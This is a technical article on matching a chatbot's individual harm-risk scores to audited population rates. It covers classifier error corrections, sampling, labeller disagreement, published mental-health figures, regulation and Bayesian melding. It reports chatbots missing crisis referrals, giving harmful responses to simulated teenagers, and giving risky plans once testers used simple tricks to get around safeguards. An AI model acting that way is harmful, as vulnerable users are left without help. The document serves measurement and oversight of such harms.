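Weaker assumptions produce ranges instead of single answers. In *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) collected 459 datasets with known true values. Where the data met their conditions, their method narrowed the Duncan–Davis limits by about 45% on average, and the narrower range still contained the true value more than 97% of the time. The ranges in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) were much less useful. The limits on gaps in pass rates were very wide, and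 a further assumption about the direction of effects narrowed them only slightly.

Unlike most of these researchers, a chatbot provider has detailed information about each user and lacks only the individual outcomes. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) mentions the electoral version of this situation, in which ballots are secret but voter files describe each voter. It notes that methods exist for this case, but that results about what they can identify are still limited.

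### Correcting for a changed base rate

A constant factor on the odds also appears in a standard correction for classifiers whose training data were unrepresentative. In a case-control study, for example, half the subjects may have the disease because the researchers chose them that way. A classifier trained on them would overestimate the risk in the general population. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), use Bayes' theorem to move the scores to a new base rate. For a yes-or-no label, their formula multiplies everyone's odds by

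[π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the rate in the training data and π′ is the rate in the new population. The formula assumes that people with the condition have the same characteristics in both populations, that people without it do too, and that only the proportions differ.

This factor can differ from e^−λ. Suppose the training data for the 1,000-user scorer had a harm rate of 0.57%, the same as its average score. Moving to 0.3% gives a factor of 0.525, compared with 0.478 for the tilt, and the scores then sum to 3.26 instead of 3.0. The sum is too high because the formula is meant for a population with a different mix of users. If harm became rarer while harmed users looked the same as before, fewer users would show warning signs. Only about 8.6 in every 1,000 would be in the top group, compared with the provider's ten, and the scores would then sum to 3.0.

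Saerens and colleagues also have a procedure for when nobody has measured the new rate. It corrects the scores using a guess, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats. They tried it on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the procedure estimated 14.7% on average. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true rate gave. (The ranking of cases did not change in this test either. Accuracy improved because more cases ended up on the right side of the 50% line.)

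For the 1,000 users, this procedure would stop immediately because the average score already equals the training rate. The scores therefore give no evidence of a lower base rate, yet the audit found about half as many cases as they predict. With only 1,000 users, this gap could be due to chance, since the original scores imply a standard deviation of 2.2 cases. Chance could not explain the same proportional gap among 100,000 users, and the provider should then suspect an error in how the scorer uses evidence about individuals. A uniform factor can't correct that kind of error, only a wrong base rate.

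### Learning from the rates of many groups

Using many rates can sometimes improve the ranking, which a single rate can't do. Learning from label proportions, a branch of machine learning, trains a classifier for individuals using only groups of unlabelled examples and the share of each label in each group. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of online advertising, where Apple's reporting system provides advertisers with only aggregate data on users' responses. The word constraints in the experiments by Bellare and colleagues had a similar effect because each word defined a group of documents with its own rate.

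Two groups can be enough. Suppose 1% of users come to harm in one region and 0.2% in another, and a certain phrase appears in the conversations of 2.480% of users in the high-rate region and 2.096% in the low-rate region. Let a be the share of harmed users who use the phrase and b the share of unharmed users who do, and assume that both are the same everywhere. Then

0.01a + 0.99b = 0.02480 and 0.002a + 0.998b = 0.02096.

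The only solution is a = 50% and b = 2%, so the phrase multiplies a user's odds of harm by 25. Data from the high-rate region alone would give only one equation, so a could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the phrase could either raise or lower those odds.

Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove a general version in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*. If a developer knows the rates for two groups and those rates differ, they can estimate any classifier's expected error without bias, and so train one. They must also know the rate in the population where the classifier will run, and must assume, as above, that harmed users look alike in both groups and that unharmed users do too. With only one group, no such estimate exists in general, even if the group's rate is known. *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021)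 covers any number of groups, as long as at least two of their rates differ.

This is difficult in practice when harms are rare, because solving the two equations means dividing by the difference between the rates. That difference is only 0.008 here, so small errors in the phrase frequencies become large errors in a. With 10,000 users in each region, the estimate of a would have a standard error of 26 percentage points from chance variation alone.

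Groups can be informative even if they differ only by chance. Busa-Fekete and colleagues assume that each group is a random sample of k users from the same population, with an overall rate p. If the share of harmed users in a group is α, their method trains on every user in it as a harmed example with weight k(α − p) + p and as an unharmed example with 1 minus that weight. With groups of 1,000 users and an overall rate of 0.3%, every user in a group with five cases counts as harmed with weight 2.003 and as unharmed with weight −1.003. These weights make no sense for any single user, but over many groups the errors cancel and the average loss is correct.

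Under the method's guarantee, a developer needs about k times as many users as with individual labels. With a single group, the method fails because the group's own share is then the only estimate of p. Every user gets a weight of 0.003, so the best classifier gives everyone a score of 0.3%.

In most applications, groups aren't random, and the harmed users in a group don't all look alike. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows groups to form in other ways, as long as each person's label depends only on that person's own features. Regions would violate this condition if one had better crisis services than another. The usual approach matches the average prediction in each group to the known share, which uses only the first moment. The paper's method also matches higher moments, such as the expected number of pairs of people who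 both have a given label.

On a standard set of photographs in ten classes, grouped at random, the method's accuracy was 94.0% for groups of 16 and 66.7% for groups of 128, compared with 93.5% and 60.0% for matching only the averages. An audit group would typically be far larger. The benefit was greater on blood cells grouped by patient, where macro-F1, which gives rare cell types as much weight as common ones, rose from 29% to 70%. All the blood-cell scores are somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on the test data. They do not prove that their method finds the right individual probabilities as data accumulate.

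Matching higher moments does not solve the problem when there is only one group. Three cases form six ordered pairs. Scores that sum to 3 give exactly six expected ordered pairs only if every score is 0 or 1. Matching both numbers would therefore mean treating three users as certain to come to harm, and any three users would match equally well.

### Matching a rate and making decisions

Many systems turn each corrected probability into a decision. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, tested what happens to decisions when the probabilities match known rates. Their model predicted the activity in a picture and who was doing it. For each activity, they required the expected share of men in the test pictures to be close to the share in the training data. Within an activity, the tilt changes the odds of "man" against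 "woman" by the same factor in every picture, just as it changes every user's odds of harm by the same factor when there is a single harm rate.

Before the correction, the model exaggerated the imbalances in its training data. The expected share of men was off by more than five percentage points for 109 activities before the correction and for 5 after it. Average bias amplification, which measures how far the predictions go beyond the existing imbalance, fell from 0.032 to −0.005. But when Jia and colleagues looked only at the model's top prediction for each picture, amplification fell only from 0.097 to 0.067. They attribute this to the bias added by having to choose one label. The correction barely changed accuracy.

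Suppose a model gives "woman" a probability of 84% in each of 100 pictures of cooking, and the correct share is 67%. The tilt lowers the probability to 67% in every picture, which matches the rate exactly, but the most likely label is still "woman" in all 100.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, had earlier constrained the top predictions directly. Their algorithm picks the best label for each picture, measures how far the resulting shares are from their targets, adjusts a multiplier for each constraint, and picks the labels again. On the same collection of pictures, amplification in the top predictions fell from 0.042 to 0.025, and the number of activities outside the margin fell from 149 to 102. In a second task, listing the objects in a picture, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.021 and violations from 38 to 16. The relative reductions in amplification, 40.5%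 and 47.5%, are larger than the 30.9% that Jia and colleagues report for top predictions, but the studies started from different levels of amplification, so the reductions are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues also note that satisfying all the constraints on decisions at once is hard in practice.

For the 1,000 users, the two approaches require shifts in opposite directions. To bring the expected count from 5.7 down to 3, the provider has to lower everyone's log-odds by 0.74. But no user has a score above 50%, so the most likely label is "no harm" for everyone, and the provider would have to raise everyone's log-odds to get any "harm" labels. At an increase of 0.85, the ten highest-scoring users all cross 50% together, so the count of "harm" labels jumps from zero to ten and no common shift produces exactly three.

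## How harm rates are measured and audited

The examples so far took the audited rate as given. For a real chatbot, auditors have to estimate it from conversations that are almost all harmless. A tiny error rate on the harmless conversations can distort the estimate more than a large error rate on the harmful ones.

### The published rates

The most detailed public figures seem to be those OpenAI released in October 2025. They cover three kinds of sensitive conversation. For each, OpenAI estimated the shares of weekly users and of messages that show possible signs of it. It also compared an updated GPT-5 with the previous version, in real traffic and on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations per area. "Failures" in the table are responses to those difficult conversations that an automated grader judged not to comply with OpenAI's guidelines.

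| Area | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in bad responses, real traffic | Failures on hard cases, before | Failures on hard cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 73% | 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 23% | 9% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% | 3% |

The user and message columns count warning signs. To measure self-harm itself, auditors would have to link accounts to medical records or follow up with users. Until someone does that, a provider can realistically match only the share of users who show signs, and its individual-level model would have to predict whether each user shows them.

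The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages because even people in crisis send many ordinary messages. Suppose 10,000 users send 50 messages each in a week. At OpenAI's rates for psychosis and mania, seven users and 50 messages show signs, or about seven messages per affected user. If everyone sent 500 messages, the same rates would imply about 70 per affected user. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how many messages people send. For suicide, the definitions also differ, since the user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

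The rate also depends on the period it covers. A weekly rate of 0.15% stays at 0.15% over four weeks if the same people show signs every week, but rises to 0.6% if they are different people each week. A provider whose scorer predicts a month ahead could therefore be wrong by a factor of four if it used the weekly rate as its target. The three user rates can't simply be added together, because some users show signs of more than one problem.

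OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February. If the October rates still held then, about 1.35 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change.

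Anthropic has published a per-conversation rate for a different kind of harm. In early 2026, its researchers and outside colleagues ran a classifier over about 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find those in which the chatbot might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000. This figure and OpenAI's measure different harms in different units, so comparing them doesn't show which chatbot is safer.

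### Risky conversations and bad responses

A provider has little control over how many people in crisis write to its chatbot, but it can change how the chatbot responds to them. The share of all messages that get a bad response to a risky situation is the product of two rates:

share of messages that are risky × share of risky messages that get a bad response.

OpenAI reported that 0.05% of messages involve suicide or self-harm. For the share of responses to those messages that are bad, it published only the change in real traffic, a 65% fall. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, which would leave 17.5 bad responses per million messages overall, or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave 1.75. A provider has to know its starting rate to hold a deployed model to a target rate.

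Failure rates on hard cases can't substitute for failure rates in real traffic, and even the relative improvement on hard cases doesn't reliably match the improvement in real traffic. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% on hard cases but by 65% in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, they fell by 61% on hard cases and 65% in real traffic.

### What classifier errors do to a rare rate

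Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so providers use a classifier to count the harmful ones. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag.

If 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 135 of them and misses 15. If its specificity is 99.5%, it also flags 499 of the other 99,850 users. It therefore flags 634 users (0.63%), and only 21% of those flags are correct. A provider that reported the flagged share as the harm rate would overstate the rate by a factor of about four.

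Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Let r be the true rate, f the flagged share, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Flags come from real cases and from false alarms, so

f = s × r + (1 − c)(1 − r).

Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

r = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

In the example, this is (0.00634 − 0.005) / 0.895, or 0.15%, which is correct.

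The formula works only if the provider knows the specificity almost exactly. In the table, the true rate is always 0.15% and the sensitivity 90%, and the provider always assumes that the specificity is 99.5%:

| Actual specificity | Users flagged per 100,000 | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 734 | 0.26% |
| 99.5% | 634 | 0.15% |
| 99.6% | 534 | 0.04% |
| 99.7% | 435 | −0.07% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate raises the estimate by three quarters or removes most of it, and an error of 0.2 points can make it negative, because false alarms outnumber real cases by more than three to one. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If sensitivity is really 80% instead of 90%, the estimate falls only to 0.13%.

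Such errors directly affect the individual scores. With a hard constraint at 0.26%, the scores of 100,000 users would add up to 262 expected cases instead of 150, unless the constraint allows for the uncertainty.

To measure specificity precisely enough to keep this one source of error within a tenth of the true rate, with 95% confidence, a provider would have to run the classifier on about 1.06 million users whom it already knows to be harmless. These users also have to be typical. If the provider tests the classifier on tricky examples, such as crime novels and essays about suicide prevention, it will probably find a lower specificity than the classifier has in everyday traffic, and the correction will then subtract too many false alarms.

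The classifier can also miss the same cases as the scorer it is supposed to correct. If both rely on explicit language, both miss people who only hint at their plans, and the audited rate will appear to confirm the scores. The audited rate is most useful when it comes from evidence that was not available to the scorer, such as hospital records.

### Measuring the rate from a sample

Auditors can avoid the correction by drawing users at random and having people label them. To pin down a rate r to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, they need

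n = 1.96² × (1 − r) / (r × 0.1²)

users. For a rate of 0.15%, that is about 256,000 correctly labelled users, of whom about 384 would be real cases. Precision depends almost entirely on the number of real cases in the sample, which is why rare harms need such large ones. The size of the whole user base hardly matters, so a provider with a billion users needs no larger sample than one with ten million.

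At five minutes per user, labelling 256,000 users would take more than 21,000 hours. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. That group reviews messages to intervene rather than to label a sample, but both tasks are distressing and depend on scarce human reviewers.

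Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed. Auditors split the users into those the classifier flags and those it doesn't, label a random sample from each group, and weight the two results by group size. In the example, 21% of flagged users are real cases, compared with 0.015% of the rest, so each label in the flagged group is much more informative. With the best allocation of labels between the groups, auditors need about 37,400 for the same precision, about 6,560 of them from flagged users. They don't need to know the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, and a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

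Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the cases the classifier missed, because auditors would find only about five of them among the roughly 30,900 unflagged users in the sample. A looser classifier with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity would reduce this uncertainty, so auditors would need only about 26,000 labels. However, it would flag more than 5% of all users, far too many for crisis staff to contact.

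Checking that a harm rate is below a cap can take fewer labels than measuring the rate. If auditors find no cases among 2,000 random users, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below a cap of 0.15%. But a provider whose true rate is half the cap would have only a 22% chance of passing this test, so a fair test needs a larger sample and has to allow a few cases.

### When the labellers disagree

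All these sample sizes assume correct labels. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless user in 1,000 as a case, the measured rate rises from 0.15% to 0.25%, however large the sample is.

Judging responses is even harder. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI in serious mental health situations agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each clinician judged half of the responses undesirable, agreement of 71–77% would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each judged only a fifth undesirable, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28.

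Clinicians' mistakes could inflate a measured failure rate, as a simple model shows. Suppose every response is either acceptable or not, and clinicians make independent mistakes, equally often in both directions. Agreement of about 74% then means that each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time. If 5% of responses are really bad, a single clinician would reject 18.5% of all responses, mostly by mistake. A majority vote of three clinicians would reject about 10.5%, twice the true rate.

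Some disagreements between reviewers probably aren't mistakes. One clinician might want a hotline number in every reply, while another might think that including one ends the conversation too early. More votes can't settle this, so the provider has to decide in its definition of harm, and the measured rate depends on its choice.

### Failure rates on chosen hard cases

Outside groups usually have no access to a provider's traffic, so they write their own prompts and count the failures. For example, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, before and after OpenAI launched extra protections for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. It also fell below the Institute's 95% threshold on three of five especially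 severe harms.

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, gives more detail from inside the Institute. When clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for crisis help, the share of responses that mentioned a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share that referred the teenager to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although the chatbot more often encouraged teens to talk to a trusted adult. The chatbot named a hotline in 23% of cases but missed only a little over a quarter of referrals, so the count must include other kinds of referral. Whether the chatbot fails in most cases or in a minority therefore depends on how a referral is defined.

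The Institute also tested whether ChatGPT alerts parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and none of these accounts triggered an alert. Four alerts arrived for other accounts, all of which had weeks of conversations on such topics.

OpenAI said these results were inaccurate because linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and most of the testing may have finished before then, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The article also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. The group replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts, as Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports. The delay could explain some of the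 missing alerts, but it is a weaker explanation for the missing hotlines because the Institute says it had confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode.

According to figures OpenAI published the same day, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or stopped within five minutes. Without a comparison group, that last figure is weak evidence that the reminders worked, because many of those conversations would have ended soon anyway. None of these figures contradicts the Institute's findings, which concern what happens to a teenager in crisis.

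The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported higher failure rates in November 2026. It judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children to be harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

For an earlier CCDH test, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, researchers invented three teenagers, wrote 20 prompts for each, and sent every prompt 20 times through the API, the developer interface. They judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the responses were independent, but closer to 13 if each of the 60 prompts nearly always produced the same kind of response. Both margins apply only to prompts of the kind these researchers write. According to PBS, the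 Associated Press reviewed some of the conversations and found that the chatbot typically warned against risky activities before giving detailed plans for them, so raters also had to decide how much a warning counts.

A 41% failure rate on chosen prompts is compatible with a very low population rate. If 0.05% of messages were as risky as CCDH's prompts and 41% of the responses to them were harmful, the rate over all messages would be about 0.02%. Testing hard prompts shows which failures are possible and whether an update fixed them. Converting the results into a population rate requires knowing how often each kind of prompt occurs in real traffic, which only the provider can measure.

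### What an audit covers today

The audited harm rate in the earlier examples has no close counterpart among chatbots yet. None of the main current arrangements caps a harm rate, and most don't involve one:

| Arrangement | Requires a numerical rate? | Outside check? | Caps a harm rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media prevalence reports | Voluntary | Sometimes | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Error rates of automated moderation | Yearly audit of the largest services | No |
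| California SB 243 | A count of crisis referrals | No | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | No | Within an agreed scope | No |

Social media companies come closest to publishing audited harm rates. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that include material against its rules, by having reviewers label a sample of views. In 2022 it published an assessment by the accounting firm EY, which concluded that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated. EY checked them against Meta's own criteria, so the audit supports the calculation more than the choice of what counts as harmful. A chatbot provider could commission a similar audit of its estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning.

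The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs these quantities, although the law doesn't require services to publish the harm rate itself. The largest platforms and search engines must also assess risks to minors and to mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. In October 2025 the European Commission was considering whether to put ChatGPT in this group, according to *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025).

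User complaints cannot replace a sample of responses. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's form for EU users. If most reports get no response, people have little reason to file them, and the number of complaints will be a poor measure of the number of harmful responses.

California's SB 243 is the US law closest to the harms discussed here. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This count is hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in distress and when the chatbot gets better at recognizing them, and a provider that missed every crisis would report zero.

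SB 53, also from California, covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Many separate suicides over a year would not normally count as one incident, so the law doesn't cover harm rates averaged over users. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor under SB 315 would probably have a harm rate to check only if the developer had included one in its framework.

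Evaluators who work inside the companies have better access than any of these outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. Both companies let the evaluators publish their findings, with some redactions. None of the evaluators seems to have published a check of a figure such as OpenAI's 0.15%. For such a check, they would need permission to draw a random sample of users, clinicians to label it, and a definition of harm that the company can't change after seeing the result.

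## Combining the two models when the population figure is uncertain

An audited harm rate has errors of its own, from sampling, classifier mistakes and disagreement between labellers. Exact matching treats the figure as correct, so any error in it affects every user's score.

Take again the provider with 100,000 users, whose scores predict 200 cases while the auditors report 100. Suppose the auditors' figure has a standard error of 20, which gives a 95% interval from about 60 to 140. Exact matching to the middle and to each end of that interval gives very different scores:

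| Audited cases | λ | 98,000 users | 1,900 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.67 | 0.009% | 0.8% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.019% | 1.5% | 53% |
| 140 | 0.51 | 0.030% | 2.4% | 64% |

These errors don't average out over users, because all the scores are too high or too low together. For most users they are also larger, in percentage terms, than the error in the total. An audit figure of 120 instead of 100 is 20% higher, but it makes everyone's odds 29% higher. The errors can also change decisions. With the 2% threshold for human review used earlier, an audit figure of 122, about one standard error higher, would send 2,000 people to review instead of 100.

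If the audit is wrong enough, matching it exactly is worse than leaving the scores unadjusted. Suppose the audit estimates 100 cases, the true figure is 150, and the scorer's only fault is that every user's log-odds are off by the same amount. The KL divergence from the correct scores is then 9.8 for the original scores and 15.3 for the matched scores. Sampling error alone would rarely put the audit off by 50 cases, but a small error in a classifier's assumed specificity easily could.

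Several noisy figures can also be inconsistent with one another, and then no model can match them all exactly. Lelièvre, Samaey and Zieliński (2018), in *Analysis of a micro-macro acceleration method with minimum relative entropy moment matching*, note that small changes in the target averages may determine whether a solution exists.

### Letting the audit's error set the penalty

Under a soft constraint, the penalty is the square of the miss divided by 2β, so a larger β weakens it. If the audit's error is roughly normal with standard error s, the natural choice is β = s². The penalty then measures, on a logarithmic scale, how improbable the audit's result would be if a given count were true.

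With s = 20, the provider minimizes the KL divergence plus (expected cases − 100)² / 800:

| Expected cases | KL divergence | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no correction) | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 175 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 141 | 13.9 | 2.1 | 16.0 |
| 100 (exact match) | 43.9 | 0 | 43.9 |

The best compromise is 175 cases, which is closer to the scorer's original prediction of 200 than to the audit's estimate of 100. This is because the KL divergence treats the scorer's total as very precise. If the scores are right and users are independent, the number of cases has a standard deviation of only 12, so the scorer's 200 ± 12 gets more weight than the audit's 100 ± 20.

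That confidence is misplaced, because the standard deviation of 12 accounts only for chance variation. It leaves out the possibility that the scorer is wrong about everyone in the same direction, which is the error the audit is meant to detect. If the provider allows for a shared error in the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.7, or about a factor of two in the odds, the compromise moves to about 110 cases.

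The opposite mistake is also easy to make, because some software averages the KL divergence over users instead of summing it. Unless the developer rescales the penalty to match, the scorer then counts as only one user's worth of evidence, and the "soft" constraint gives an almost exact match to the audited rate. To set the penalty's weight, the provider therefore has to judge how far its scorer's total could be off, in addition to using the audit's standard error.

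### Bayesian melding

Bayesian melding makes both judgements explicit by giving each source a full probability distribution for the population figure. Statisticians first developed it to estimate how fast whale populations grow, and David Poole and Adrian Raftery published the current version in 2000.

*Probabilistic projections of HIV prevalence using Bayesian melding* (Alkema, Raftery and Clark, 2007) applies Bayesian melding to a model that UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, uses for national epidemics. The model turns four inputs, such as the rate of infection and the year the epidemic began, into a curve of the share of people infected over time. Experts' partial knowledge of the inputs implies a distribution over curves. Experts also know something about the curves directly, such as that prevalence in 1980 was below 10%. To combine the two, Alkema and colleagues drew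 random inputs, ran the model on each, discarded the curves that broke the experts' limits, and weighted the rest by how well they fitted data from antenatal clinics. For urban Uganda, where prevalence had peaked at around 28% in 1990, the 95% interval for prevalence in 2010 was 2% to 7%.

For a chatbot provider, the scores take the place of the inputs and the number of cases takes the place of the curve. Let m(c) be the probability that the individual-level model implies for a total of c cases, and a(c) the probability that the audit gives to the same total. Melding combines them in a weighted geometric average, also called a logarithmic pool:

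pooled(c) ∝ m(c)^α × a(c)^(1−α).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the individual-level model. To carry the pooled distribution back to the users, melding changes the probability of each labelling Y with φ(Y) cases to

p̃(Y) ∝ p(Y) × [a(φ(Y)) / m(φ(Y))]^(1−α).

Dividing by m takes out the scorer's own view of the total, and multiplying by a puts in the audit's. At α = 0 the replacement is complete, and at α = 1 nothing changes. (Zhong and colleagues apply this correction to the prior, before the model sees an individual's data. Here p(Y) already includes the evidence about each user.)

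The formula has the same structure as the exponential tilt, which multiplies p(Y) by e^(−λφ(Y)). Zhong and colleagues show that the two methods give identical results if

−λφ(Y) = (1 − α) ln[a(φ(Y)) / m(φ(Y))].

An added constant makes no difference because rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes it. For a single harm count, the condition requires the logarithm of a/m to be a linear function of the count. This is true if both distributions are bell curves of the same width. If the widths differ, the logarithm also contains the square of the count, and posterior regularization would also need a constraint on the average squared count to give the same answer.

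Melding and exact matching can therefore give the same average with different uncertainty. In the example, exact matching to 100 cases leaves a standard deviation of about 8, so the provider would expect between 83 and 117 cases. Melding with α = 0 keeps the audit's uncertainty and gives a range of about 60 to 140. Both methods give a user in the top group a probability of harm of about 52% or 53%, so the choice between them matters mainly for decisions about totals, such as how many crisis staff to hire.

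Melding adds no information about which users are at risk, for the same reason as the tilt.

### Choosing the weight, and when not to combine

The result depends heavily on α:

| Weight on the scorer (α) | Pooled number of cases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 146 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 14 |
| 1 | 200 | 12 |

The modeller has to choose this weight because it can't be calculated. *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding* (2021), which extends the idea to models that share a common quantity, has the modeller set the weights subjectively to represent prior knowledge. Zhong and colleagues fix α, although they note that inferring it would be interesting.

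Another option is a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the two distributions. In the example, it would have one peak near 100 and another near 200, which at least shows the disagreement. A "product of experts" multiplies the distributions at full weight. It also peaks at about 175, but its standard deviation is about 10, so it would be narrower than either distribution even though the two conflict. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) describes this as arguably the least intuitive option because the result is so concentrated.

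The same paper advises against melding when the sources conflict substantially, as they do in the example. The scorer and the audit differ by 100 cases, more than four times the combined standard deviation of 23. An answer of 175 is a poor compromise because it is almost four standard errors above the audit's figure and two standard deviations below the scorer's. The provider should find out which source is wrong before combining them. If it concludes that the scorer's total was never reliable, it can widen m accordingly, and the conflict mostly disappears.

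A practical difficulty supports the same conclusion. The sampling method that Alkema and colleagues used works only if some of the random draws fall close to the outside estimate. A total of 100 is more than eight standard deviations below the scorer's prediction, so practically no simulated labelling would have so few cases, and there would be nothing to reweight.

### Latent melding and the electricity experiments

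Population figures often depend on something nobody observed. A washing machine's daily electricity use, for example, depends on how many loads the household ran. A survey average combines households that ran no loads that day with households that ran three, so it may not be accurate for either group.

Zhong and colleagues developed latent Bayesian melding for such cases. They replace a(c) with a distribution that depends on the hidden quantity, here the number of uses, and estimate that quantity together with the individual-level model's unknowns. Summing over every possible number of uses would take a lot of computation, so they look for the single most probable combination of values, which they describe as a rough approximation.

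In the tests on household meter readings, the individual-level model treated each appliance as switching between three states, such as off and on. A survey of 251 English households provided the population information, which consisted of typical daily energy use, hours of use and number of uses.

The first test used one day from each of 100 households, with the appliance readings added up to stand in for the meter. The second used ten days of real meter readings from six households. For the third, Zhong and colleagues kept the model trained on the survey but applied it to a month of data from each of three homes in UK-DALE, a separate British dataset. The table gives the errors in daily summaries, with the spread of the results after the ± sign:

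| Test | Error in | No population information | Posterior regularization | Latent melding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 households | Total energy | 1.42 ± 0.39 | 0.86 ± 0.39 | 0.87 ± 0.37 |
| | Duration of use | 1.56 ± 0.23 | 0.83 ± 0.53 | 0.76 ± 0.32 |
| | Number of uses | 1.41 ± 0.31 | 1.57 ± 0.66 | 0.79 ± 0.35 |
| 6 households | Total energy | 2.26 ± 0.86 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.68 ± 0.19 |
| | Duration of use | 1.91 ± 0.67 | 0.68 ± 0.18 | 0.61 ± 0.22 |
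| | Number of uses | 1.12 ± 0.17 | 1.65 ± 0.49 | 0.98 ± 0.32 |
| UK-DALE | Total energy | 1.99 ± 0.52 | 0.82 ± 0.38 | 0.89 ± 0.38 |
| | Duration of use | 2.81 ± 0.79 | 1.68 ± 1.21 | 0.49 ± 0.33 |
| | Number of uses | 1.37 ± 0.28 | 1.90 ± 0.52 | 0.59 ± 0.21 |

Both methods cut the error in total energy by about the same amount, more than a third. Posterior regularization made estimates of the number of uses less accurate in all three tests, while latent melding made them more accurate each time. A provider that matches its model to one population figure should therefore check how this affects the quantities it did not match, and even some of those it did.

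The spreads are wide, and for duration in the first two tests they are much larger than the difference between the methods. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of melding, because only the melding model accounted for how energy and duration depend on the number of uses. Some of the improvement probably comes from that extra information.

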